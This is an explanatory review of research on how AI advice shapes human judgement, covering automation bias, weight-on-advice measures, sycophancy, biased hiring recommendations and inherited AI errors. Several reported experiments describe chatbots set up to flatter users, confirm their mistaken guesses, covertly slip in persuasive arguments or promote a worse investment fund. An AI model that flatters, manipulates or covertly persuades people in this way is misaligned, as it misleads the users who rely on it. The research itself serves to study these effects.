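# How biased and agreeable AI changes human judgement: the evidence on automation bias, persuasion and deliberation

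## What AI bias, automation bias and persuasion mean, and how their effects are measured

Many people now get advice, drafts, arguments and reassurance from AI systems, and psychologists, computer scientists and political scientists run experiments to find out how this affects human judgement. Most recent experiments use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained to produce text that are behind chatbots and writing assistants. Older experiments use simpler automated aids, such as cockpit warnings or the alerts in hospital prescribing software. In both, a person has to make a decision or form an opinion, a machine offers something that may be wrong or one-sided, and researchers record what the person does next.

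Someone might ask a chatbot whether to repair an eleven-year-old car or replace it. If the chatbot consistently undervalues older cars, perhaps because the prices in its training data are out of date, it is making a systematic error. This pushes all users in the same direction, whereas random errors would push some towards repair and others towards replacement. The chatbot might also give more room to the arguments for electric cars than to the arguments against them, whoever asks. Such an answer is slanted towards one opinion even if everything in it is true. Or the chatbot might agree with whichever option the owner seems to prefer. The direction of this excessive agreement depends on the user.

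### The main terms

AI bias is a systematic tilt in an AI system's output. It includes errors in one direction, slanted opinions and favouritism towards one group of people, such as when a hiring tool ranks applicants higher for having local-sounding names.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. It is not obvious how much is too much, because a user's opinion is itself evidence. If a mechanic tells a chatbot that a gearbox is failing, the chatbot should raise its estimate of the probability that it is. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for testing LLMs, therefore sets a baseline for how much a rational system would change its estimate, and isolates any extra change that occurs because the opinion comes from the user.

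A sycophantic chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked people to work out the rule behind number sequences, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was "three even numbers". When a participant guessed "increases by two", one version of the chatbot was instructed to offer a confirming example, such as 8-10-12. That example fits both the guess and the true rule, so it cannot show that the guess is wrong. The sequence 2-8-14 would, because it fits the true rule but does not increase by two.

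Automation bias occurs when people rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves, and so adopt its errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) divides the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error means acting on wrong advice, as when the car's owner scraps a sound vehicle because of a bad valuation. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the chatbot's checklist leaves out unpaid finance and the owner buys a used replacement without checking for it. The term still covers both types, including in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

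Persuasion is a change in a person's belief or attitude caused by a message or conversation. It can correct a false belief or create one. Someone who copies a figure from a chatbot without changing their beliefs or attitudes has relied on it but has not been persuaded. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) uses a wider term from social psychology, social influence, for any shift in thoughts, feelings, attitudes or behaviour that results from interaction with others.

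Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against before deciding. People do it both in groups and alone. The political theorist Robert Goodin called the solitary kind "deliberation within".

### Weight on advice

For numerical judgements, the standard measure of reliance is the weight on advice. A participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

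Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, receives the advice "60", and settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, because the person moved halfway to the advice. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

A person's first estimate helps show whether they took the machine's advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that someone whose final answer is close to the machine's could have taken its advice and moved a long way, or could have thought much the same at the start and not moved at all.

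*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These figures are a useful comparison for AI advice, but the weight someone gives advice is not enough to judge whether they relied on it too much, because that depends on whose estimate was better.

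Very different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. A person who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising, as Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. They had 89 participants judge the proportions of blue and orange in a display, with recommendations from a machine, over enough trials to examine each person separately. Most participants did average their own judgement with the machine's recommendation, but the researchers could only know this from the individual responses.

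The formula can also be misleading. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, someone who first estimates 59 coins, hears 60 and ends at 62 has a weight of 3, which suggests extraordinary deference even though the estimate changed by only three coins.

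None of these measures works for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a tissue sample contains cancer. For those, researchers can count how often people change a correct initial judgement after receiving wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, uses this approach because it separates the AI's influence from mistakes people would have made anyway.

### Percentage points and standard deviations

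Studies of opinion mostly report shifts in two units. Percentage points are the simpler. Jakesch and colleagues had people write a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant that suggested favourable text. Afterwards 45% of the assisted writers said that social media is good for society, against 35% of those who wrote unaided. The difference is 10 percentage points. (It is also a 29% increase on the original 35%, so a bare "29% more" would give a rather different impression.)

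The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of people's answers around their average. Dividing a shift in answers by the SD lets readers compare results from a five-point scale with results from a hundred-point scale. Many papers call the result Cohen's d when it compares the averages of two groups.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) give the same results in several ways in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a study of attitudes to universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). One conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the participant's position moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or about half a point on a five-point scale, and support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points. Another chatbot slipped in arguments where they fitted. Over eight weeks, it moved attitudes by 0.034 SD and support for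 the payment by about 1 percentage point.

There is no fixed conversion between standard deviations and percentage points. If answers follow a bell curve and the cutoff between support and opposition is in the middle, a shift of 0.36 SD moves about 14% of people across it. Velez and colleagues got 21 points partly because their SD figure averages three questions, while their percentage comes from one of them and counts neutral answers as opposition. A percentage-point effect is easier to picture, but it depends heavily on where the cutoff is and how many people's answers were near it.

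### What the comparison group decides

Measuring an effect requires a comparison. Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients, each with one dangerous medicine on the list. The software gave correct alerts in some cases, missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one in others, and gave no alerts in the rest. The students could consult a drug reference throughout.

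| Alerts | Scenarios with an omission error (missed the dangerous medicine) | Scenarios with a commission error (left out a safe medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Incorrect alerts raised omission errors by 28.7 percentage points compared with no alerts, and by 69.5 points compared with correct alerts. The first figure measures the harm faulty software does to someone who could have worked without it. The second also includes the help that correct alerts would have given, so using it to measure the harm from bad advice would more than double the estimate.

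Questions of opinion often have no correct answer to serve as a benchmark, so researchers test assistants with opposite slants. Besides the assistant that favoured social media, Jakesch and colleagues gave another group an assistant that criticised it. Compared with writing unaided, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD, each in the direction of its slant. These opposite shifts cannot be explained entirely by writing tools making people warmer towards technology. Comparing the two assisted groups directly would give a gap of about 0.41 SD, nearly twice the effect of either assistant, but only because it adds the two shifts together.

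A supposedly neutral AI can be an unreliable baseline for measuring the effect of a biased one, because it may also shift people's views. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared liberal, conservative and neutral versions of GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. On topics that liberals tend to support, the neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction. The liberal version showed no additional effect compared with the neutral one, but it could still have influenced participants.

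Batista and Griffiths found something similar with sycophancy. Only 8.4% of participants found the number rule with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses, but only 5.9% found it with the unmodified chatbot. Comparing only those two groups would have suggested that confirmation does no damage. The effect showed up in comparison with another group, who saw even-number sequences chosen without regard to their guesses. In that group, 29.5% found the rule.

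Time complicates the choice further. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) distinguishes people who have never had an algorithm's help, people getting it for the first time, people used to it, and people who have just lost it. Comparing habitual users with first-time users shows whether reliance grows or fades. Comparing people who have lost the algorithm with people who never had it can reveal a decline in skill. It can also reveal bias inheritance, in which a person keeps making an AI's systematic error after losing access to the AI. Of the 274 randomised trials the paper reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use, so most of the trial evidence does not address these questions.

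### Judging the quality of deliberation

People can copy a right answer, or think carefully and still reach a wrong one, so researchers also try to measure how people reason. For an individual, they can count the counterarguments the person considered. Argument repertoire, for instance, is the number of relevant reasons a person can give for their own view and for the opposing one.

Another test is whether confidence matches accuracy: answers that a person holds with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. A third is willingness to suspend judgement, which means declining to answer when one doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used both. They asked about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let participants decline any question. Declining less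 often would be an improvement if the AI's advice were good, so they chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In their first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, which recorded confidence and had no money at stake, access to AI raised the average confidence score from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

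Studies of group deliberation need other measures, most commonly the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists devised for parliamentary debates. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to three-person online chats. This version scores each relevant message on how well the speaker justifies a position, whether the justification appeals to wider interests, respect for groups, respect for others' demands, respect for counterarguments, efforts to build consensus, and general engagement. An LLM scored the messages, and humans checked a sample.

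These scores do not measure the range of views that participants heard. Li and colleagues tried to put at least one supporter and one opponent of a policy in every group, but on some topics too few participants took the minority side. For example, 52.8% of the groups discussing public broadcasting had no opposing views. They therefore analysed one-sided and two-sided groups separately as well as together.

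A single index number also hides weaknesses in the scoring. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two independent AI models rated 35 debates between simulated citizens. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.71 on whether speakers responded to one another's points but only 0.27 on how well speakers justified their positions. Monologues scored at least as high as debates on justification, concern for the common good and respect. This supports the criticism in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) that the index measures how participants talk, not whether they reason together. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) lists several alternatives, including a listening quality index and a deliberative reasoning index.

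With so many possible measures and comparisons, researchers could pick whichever gave a striking result. Preregistration guards against this by having them file their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, so that readers can tell a prediction from a pattern noticed afterwards. Marcoccia and colleagues, for example, had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of financial stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know". They reported that their three experiments did not support this prediction.

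Researchers interpret the evidence from such experiments differently. Some emphasise that people follow wrong AI advice, absorb an AI's slant without noticing, or change their minds in conversation with it. Others worry more that agreeable AI hardens existing views or that AI makes people reason less. Still others find that AI can improve beliefs and group deliberation, and some think its influence in ordinary use is small. They mainly disagree about whether laboratory effects carry over to everyday life, whether following AI advice is a mistake at all, and whether warnings, training and human oversight protect people.

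## The view that people follow wrong AI advice

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. For example, a radiologist checks the software's reading of a scan, or a recruiter looks over the shortlist before the company rejects anyone. Kyra Wilson, who led an experiment on hiring, told the University of Washington's news office that this is "the dominant model right now". She cited a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

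Wilson and many other researchers think this safeguard is weak. In their view, people supervising a fallible system often miss its errors, even ones they could have spotted alone. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy.

The claim about how people would have done working alone is the hardest to prove, because it requires comparing them with people who got no advice, and several of the best-known experiments do not include that comparison.

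### Cockpits, heart traces and mammograms

The idea comes from aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students carried out a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and it was usually but not always right. The others had only the instruments, which were completely reliable, and they did better at monitoring. The students with the computer missed events that it failed to announce (omission errors) and followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and the gauges in front of them (commission errors). Researchers still count both kinds of error.

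Skitka and her colleagues suspected that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, quotes this passage.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed this into a general account that explained automation bias by where people direct their attention. A pilot with several things to do at once has to neglect something, and will tend to neglect whatever the machine seems to be handling. This explains omission errors, since nobody is watching the gauge. Commission errors are harder to explain, because people sometimes look straight at the information that contradicts the machine and still do not take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts make these errors as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent them.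 On their account, people can make such errors without being lazy or ignorant.

Researchers soon found the same pattern outside simulators, in real medical care. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong interpretation in a quarter of cases, though not in most. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

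The figures from mammography are much worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment, published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

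When the suggestion was correct, experience made almost no difference. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped somewhat here, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

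The radiologists were not using a real product, and it would be unusual for a system to be wrong on 30% of mammograms after a perfect start. The figures also compare readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with wrong ones. Radiologists reading alone would have got some of those 12 mammograms wrong too, and the figures do not show how many.

### Physicians with ChatGPT

Unlike older aids, LLMs give fluent explanations, and physicians can choose whether to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports the clearest test with physicians, a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

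The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could use ordinary reference sources and could choose whether to look at diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians only, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

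Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was similar for the most likely diagnosis, which participants got right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

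These averages probably understate how much a planted error lowered the scores of physicians who read it. Only half the cases in the flawed group contained errors, so if performance on the other half was unaffected, the errors lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 23 points, twice the raw difference of 11.6. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors.

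However, the control group had AI too, so the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed recommendations than they would have without AI, or by how much. Comparing incorrect with correct alerts in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment has the same problem. If physicians without AI would have scored 85% on these six cases, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by nearly 12 points. If they would have scored 75%, the drop was under 2 points. If they would have scored 65%, even the flawed ChatGPT improved their scores, because half its recommendations were still sound.

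Nor can it tell us what the AI course achieved. Everyone had taken it, so the result shows that trained physicians still miss errors, but not whether they miss fewer than untrained ones. (A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warning signals help.)

A classroom exercise partly shows what people would have done alone. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. The chatbot's advice contained no planted errors. The students' accuracy improved overall, especially among those whose first rankings were less accurate. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94.

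The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who got better and those who got worse both rated its influence higher than those who did not change. They knew the chatbot had influenced them but apparently could not tell whether it had helped. This fits the view that people are poor judges of AI advice, but it also shows that poor judges can improve on average if the advice is good enough. The study had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without the chatbot, so some of the changes in both directions may have come from second thoughts.

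### A choice with a clearly worse option

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) describe an investment experiment that includes the comparison missing from the Pakistani trial. Participants chose between two virtual index funds and earned more if they chose well. One fund was always cheaper, whatever amount they invested, but this was not immediately obvious from how the offers were presented. Some participants chose alone and others had advice from a chatbot (University of Bayreuth, 2026). The researchers controlled whether the advice was correct.

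Compared with people who chose without advice, people were over 20 percentage points more likely to choose the better fund when a chatbot promoted it, and almost 30 points less likely when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Because one fund was objectively worse, this is good evidence that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice.

Greubel and colleagues also presented the chatbot to some participants as the bank's own and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the outcome. This did not reduce the chatbot's influence. The chatbot had instructions to promote one fund, so it resembles a dishonest adviser more than a system that makes an occasional mistake. It could also argue for the fund in conversation, whereas reviewers of medical scans or job applications usually see only a recommendation.

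### Recruiters and a biased shortlist

Hiring is harder to study in this way, because reasonable people can disagree about which applicant is best. Researchers can still detect the effect of AI bias across many decisions, by checking whether recruiters given the same kinds of applicants choose one group more often when the AI favours it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations. Half the occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the researchers had checked beforehand that all four were similarly qualified. The fifth was plainly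 unqualified, included partly to catch inattentive participants. Anyone who did not pick him had to choose two applicants from one racial group and one from the other.

Each participant did this four times. The first round had no AI recommendations. The other three, in random order, had balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, all simulated by the researchers. To set the moderate bias, they measured how often three real language models favoured white applicants, and used those rates or reversed them. In the severe version, the simulated AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

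The table shows how often participants picked more white than non-white applicants, according to the researchers' statistical model. The figures in brackets show how often the AI's recommendations favoured white applicants.

| Simulated AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% (50%) | 54% (50%) |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 75% (74%) | 70% (77%) |
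| Moderate bias towards non-white applicants | 25% (26%) | 23% (24%) |
| White applicants only | 90% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| Non-white applicants only | 9% (0%) | 14% (0%) |

Participants followed the moderate bias so closely that their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. They resisted the severe bias a little, but still followed it 85% to 91% of the time. The direction of the bias made little difference, so prejudice against one group cannot explain the results. Some of the shifts under moderate bias are less certain. For low-status jobs, for example, the difference between 54% with balanced recommendations and 70% with a moderate bias towards white applicants was not statistically significant. The shifts under severe bias were clear for both kinds of job.

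This experiment compares biased AI with no AI, and the effect is very large. But it is weaker evidence that people follow advice they could have recognised as wrong. The four serious applicants were about equally good, so participants with no strong preference could follow the AI without choosing worse applicants. Participants also saw each level of bias only once. A recommendation of two white men out of four good applicants could easily be chance, and a pattern would only show over several such shortlists. A real recruiter who used the same tool for months would have more chances to notice the bias, but might also stop checking for it.

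A low opinion of the AI's recommendations did not reliably protect participants from their influence. People who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants for high-status jobs after an AI recommended only non-white ones. Among people who said the recommendations had not been important to their decisions, choices changed by an average of 4% when a severe bias matched common racial stereotypes and by 49.3% when it went against them. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that people's own reports are a poor measure of whether the AI influenced them.

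Half the participants took an implicit-association test before they screened anyone. This test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures when two categories share a key, such as "white" and "high status", and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test first raised the preference for Black applicants for high-status jobs by 13.0% and for Hispanic applicants by 12.7%, and it lowered the preference for Asian applicants for low-status jobs by 12.6%. The University of Washington reported this as a 13% drop in bias, but only the overall pattern was statistically significant, not any of the individual comparisons. The pattern concerned which applicants people matched with which jobs. Wilson and colleagues report no significant reduction in the AI's influence, so the test may have made people less inclined to follow stereotypes without making them less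 inclined to follow the AI's advice.

### Effort, attitudes and money

If people let errors through because checking is tiring, the amount of work a correction takes should matter. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. (Scopes are categories of greenhouse gas emissions, such as those from a company's own operations or from the electricity it buys.) The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves, modelling the mistakes on ones real LLMs had made.

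The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored only the remaining seven, of which four were wrong. A worker who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%, but workers averaged about two-thirds.

Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They let through more wrong suggestions than the other workers did, as the attention account would predict, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. So the extra work made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In a hospital, where a missed tumour is worse than a needless second look, that reluctance could do more harm even if the number of mistakes stayed the same.

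Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct suggestions, but this had little effect on their accuracy because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, rejecting suggestions as readily could do more harm than good.

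Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Half the workers could win £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to change behaviour, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that the workers were already doing their best and that the task was hard.

The types of error suggest that much of what looks like deference in this experiment may be ordinary difficulty. Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. In another case, the AI's suggestion was right, but confirming it required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Wrongly disagreeing with the AI is the opposite of automation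 bias. The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the other mistakes people would have made anyway.

Two smaller results don't fit well with the idea that people come to trust a system and then become less careful. Workers whose first three suggestions were wrong did about as well afterwards as those whose first three were right, whereas Dratsch and colleagues had deliberately started with ten correct suggestions to make their system credible. The workers had to notice the early errors themselves, however, so those who missed them had no reason to become suspicious. Workers also spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, 54 seconds against 55.

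### The objection that people distrust algorithms

A long line of research seems to point the other way. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed people an algorithm's forecasts and the true outcomes, then let them choose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm or on a human forecaster. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. If it is common, the main danger is that people ignore good advice from machines, and worries about blind obedience are misplaced.

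Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people put more weight on numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people, even though only the supposed source differed. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. But professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did.

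These findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the studies measured different things. Dietvorst and his colleagues asked which forecaster people would choose after they had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and her colleagues measured how far people moved towards advice they had been given, without any record of past mistakes. Someone can dislike an adviser and still be swayed by its recommendations. Many AI users also never find out which answers were wrong, so they don't have the experience that produced the aversion in Dietvorst's study.

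In investment experiments that Andreas Kappes and colleagues reported in November 2026, people preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced them just as much. Musso and Kappes (2023) had earlier described how to compare the advice people say they want with how they use the advice they get. In two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants, they asked people which kind of adviser they preferred. Participants then played an investment game for money over 32 or 26 rounds, with advice from either an AI or a human.

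The same split appears with moral advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett gave people everyday moral dilemmas and then advice from a human or an LLM. Participants rated the human advisers as more trustworthy, but the LLMs persuaded them equally. The researchers distinguish between people who find the AI's reasons convincing and people who simply defer to it. Only deference fits the view that people fail to check AI advice, and we cannot tell from a change of mind alone whether someone was convinced or deferred.

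Other comparisons between human and AI advice have produced different results. In Greubel and colleagues' study, human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a particular fund were significantly less effective than the chatbot. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts found that 384 participants put more weight on investment advice when they thought a human had given it, but only when the advice was to invest less than they had planned. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect". So AI advice is not always as influential as human advice. The view that people follow wrong AI advice does not depend on its being so, because a recommendation can do a lot of damage even if it carries less weight than a colleague's would.

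Distrust probably matters most when people can avoid the AI. Around 30% of the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did not consult ChatGPT, so its errors could not influence them. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues' participants saw the recommendations on the same screen as the CVs. Professionals can also overrule recommendations they are required to look at, as judges and officials often do with risk scores.

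A trial in working clinics gives some support to the objection. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compares the notes of physicians whose consultations were assisted by a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians without it. If physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments, the two sets of notes should have differed. A classification analysis could barely distinguish them, and there were no significant differences in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plan. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but much weaker evidence about whether physicians accepted the chatbot's errors, because accepting a wrong suggestion once in fifty patients would barely affect an analysis that looks for systematic differences across all the notes.

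## The view that people absorb an AI's slant without noticing

In most experiments on wrong advice, people can see the AI's recommendation while they decide. Some psychologists and computer scientists think that people who work with a slanted AI also gradually take on its slant and carry it into judgements they make without the AI, usually without realising it. If they are right, taking the AI away would not be enough to remove its influence.

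This view covers two different processes. People can learn a rule from examples, so someone who watches an AI label hundreds of scans can pick up its way of labelling them, including its mistakes. People can also absorb an opinion while writing, if an assistant keeps offering to finish their sentences with arguments for one side. Experiments on learning from examples mostly use tasks with a right answer, while experiments on writing use political and social questions.

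### Learning a rule from an AI's mistakes

To test whether a bias outlasts the AI that caused it, researchers need a task people do well unaided, an AI that is wrong in one particular way, and a period afterwards without the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023) designed their experiments along these lines in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*.

The researchers invented a disease, Lindsay Syndrome, and simulated tissue samples made up of 2,500 cells in two colours. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and negative if it had more light ones. Half the participants learned the opposite rule, so that a preference for one colour could not explain the results. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded anyone who still could not classify five out of six samples correctly on a second attempt.

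Participants then classified 60 samples. Half of the participants worked alone, and the other half saw a label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", which supposedly came from an AI. The label was correct for 50 samples. The other ten had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which made them negative, but the AI labelled them all positive. None of these appeared among the first ten samples, so the AI looked reliable at first.

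In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, people who worked alone misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten problem samples, while people with the AI misclassified 2.21, which is ordinary automation bias. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone classified alone. In the third, 197 people did one phase with the AI and one without, in different orders. The table shows how often they misclassified the problem samples.

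| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the error rate halved once the AI was gone but was still more than three times that of people who had never had it. In the third, it hardly fell at all. These people kept making the AI's particular mistake, and general carelessness doesn't explain it, since their error rates on all the other clear-cut samples were 5% or lower.

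Doing the task alone first did not make people better at resisting the AI later, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. People who first worked through 40 samples on their own got only 7% of the problem samples wrong, but once they had the AI, they repeated its errors as often as people who had started with it.

There are two plausible explanations for the errors people kept making after the AI was removed. They may have got used to reading the label instead of looking at the cells, and needed time to start looking carefully again. Or they may have learned a new rule, in which a sample could count as positive with fewer dark cells than the instructions required. To help tell these apart, the researchers included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. Random guessing would give about 2.5 positives. In the second experiment, people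 who had worked with the AI gave the answer that matched its bias an average of 2.91 times out of five, against 2.15 for the others. In the third experiment, the figures were 3.72 and 2.65. This favours the new rule, since being slow to look carefully again would not by itself make people lean towards "positive".

People differed widely from the average. In the second phase of the second experiment, the mean error rate was 18% but the standard deviation was 31 percentage points, which can't happen if everyone makes about one mistake in five. Some people must have inherited a lot of the bias while many others inherited little or none.

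Many people in the second and third experiments did notice that the AI made mistakes, but copied them anyway. When asked afterwards, 58% of those who had worked with the AI in the second experiment said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 80.7% of participants in the third. Recognising which of their own habits came from the AI would have been much harder than noticing that it was sometimes wrong.

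*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a later paper which found that warnings can reduce this kind of learning, describes a similar case from real clinical work. In this case study by Kwong and colleagues, clinicians repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions, and their own decisions changed without their intending it. Kwong and colleagues believed that the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model relied on. A case study cannot rule out other causes, but this one suggests that people outside the laboratory can pick up an AI's rule without being taught it.

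### An algorithm that enlarged a small human bias

Vicente and Matute designed the AI's mistakes themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether a bias could begin with people, grow in an algorithm trained on their judgements, and then pass to other people.

They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition algorithm on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

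The bias grew because the human answers were inconsistent as well as slightly tilted towards "sad". Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the algorithm on two artificial sets of answers, one accurate and one random, each tilted by 3 percentage points towards "sad". The algorithm trained on the accurate answers also had a bias of 3 points, while the one trained on random answers classified every set of faces as sad. If the faces contain no clue to the answer, the algorithm can best match its training data by always giving the more common answer.

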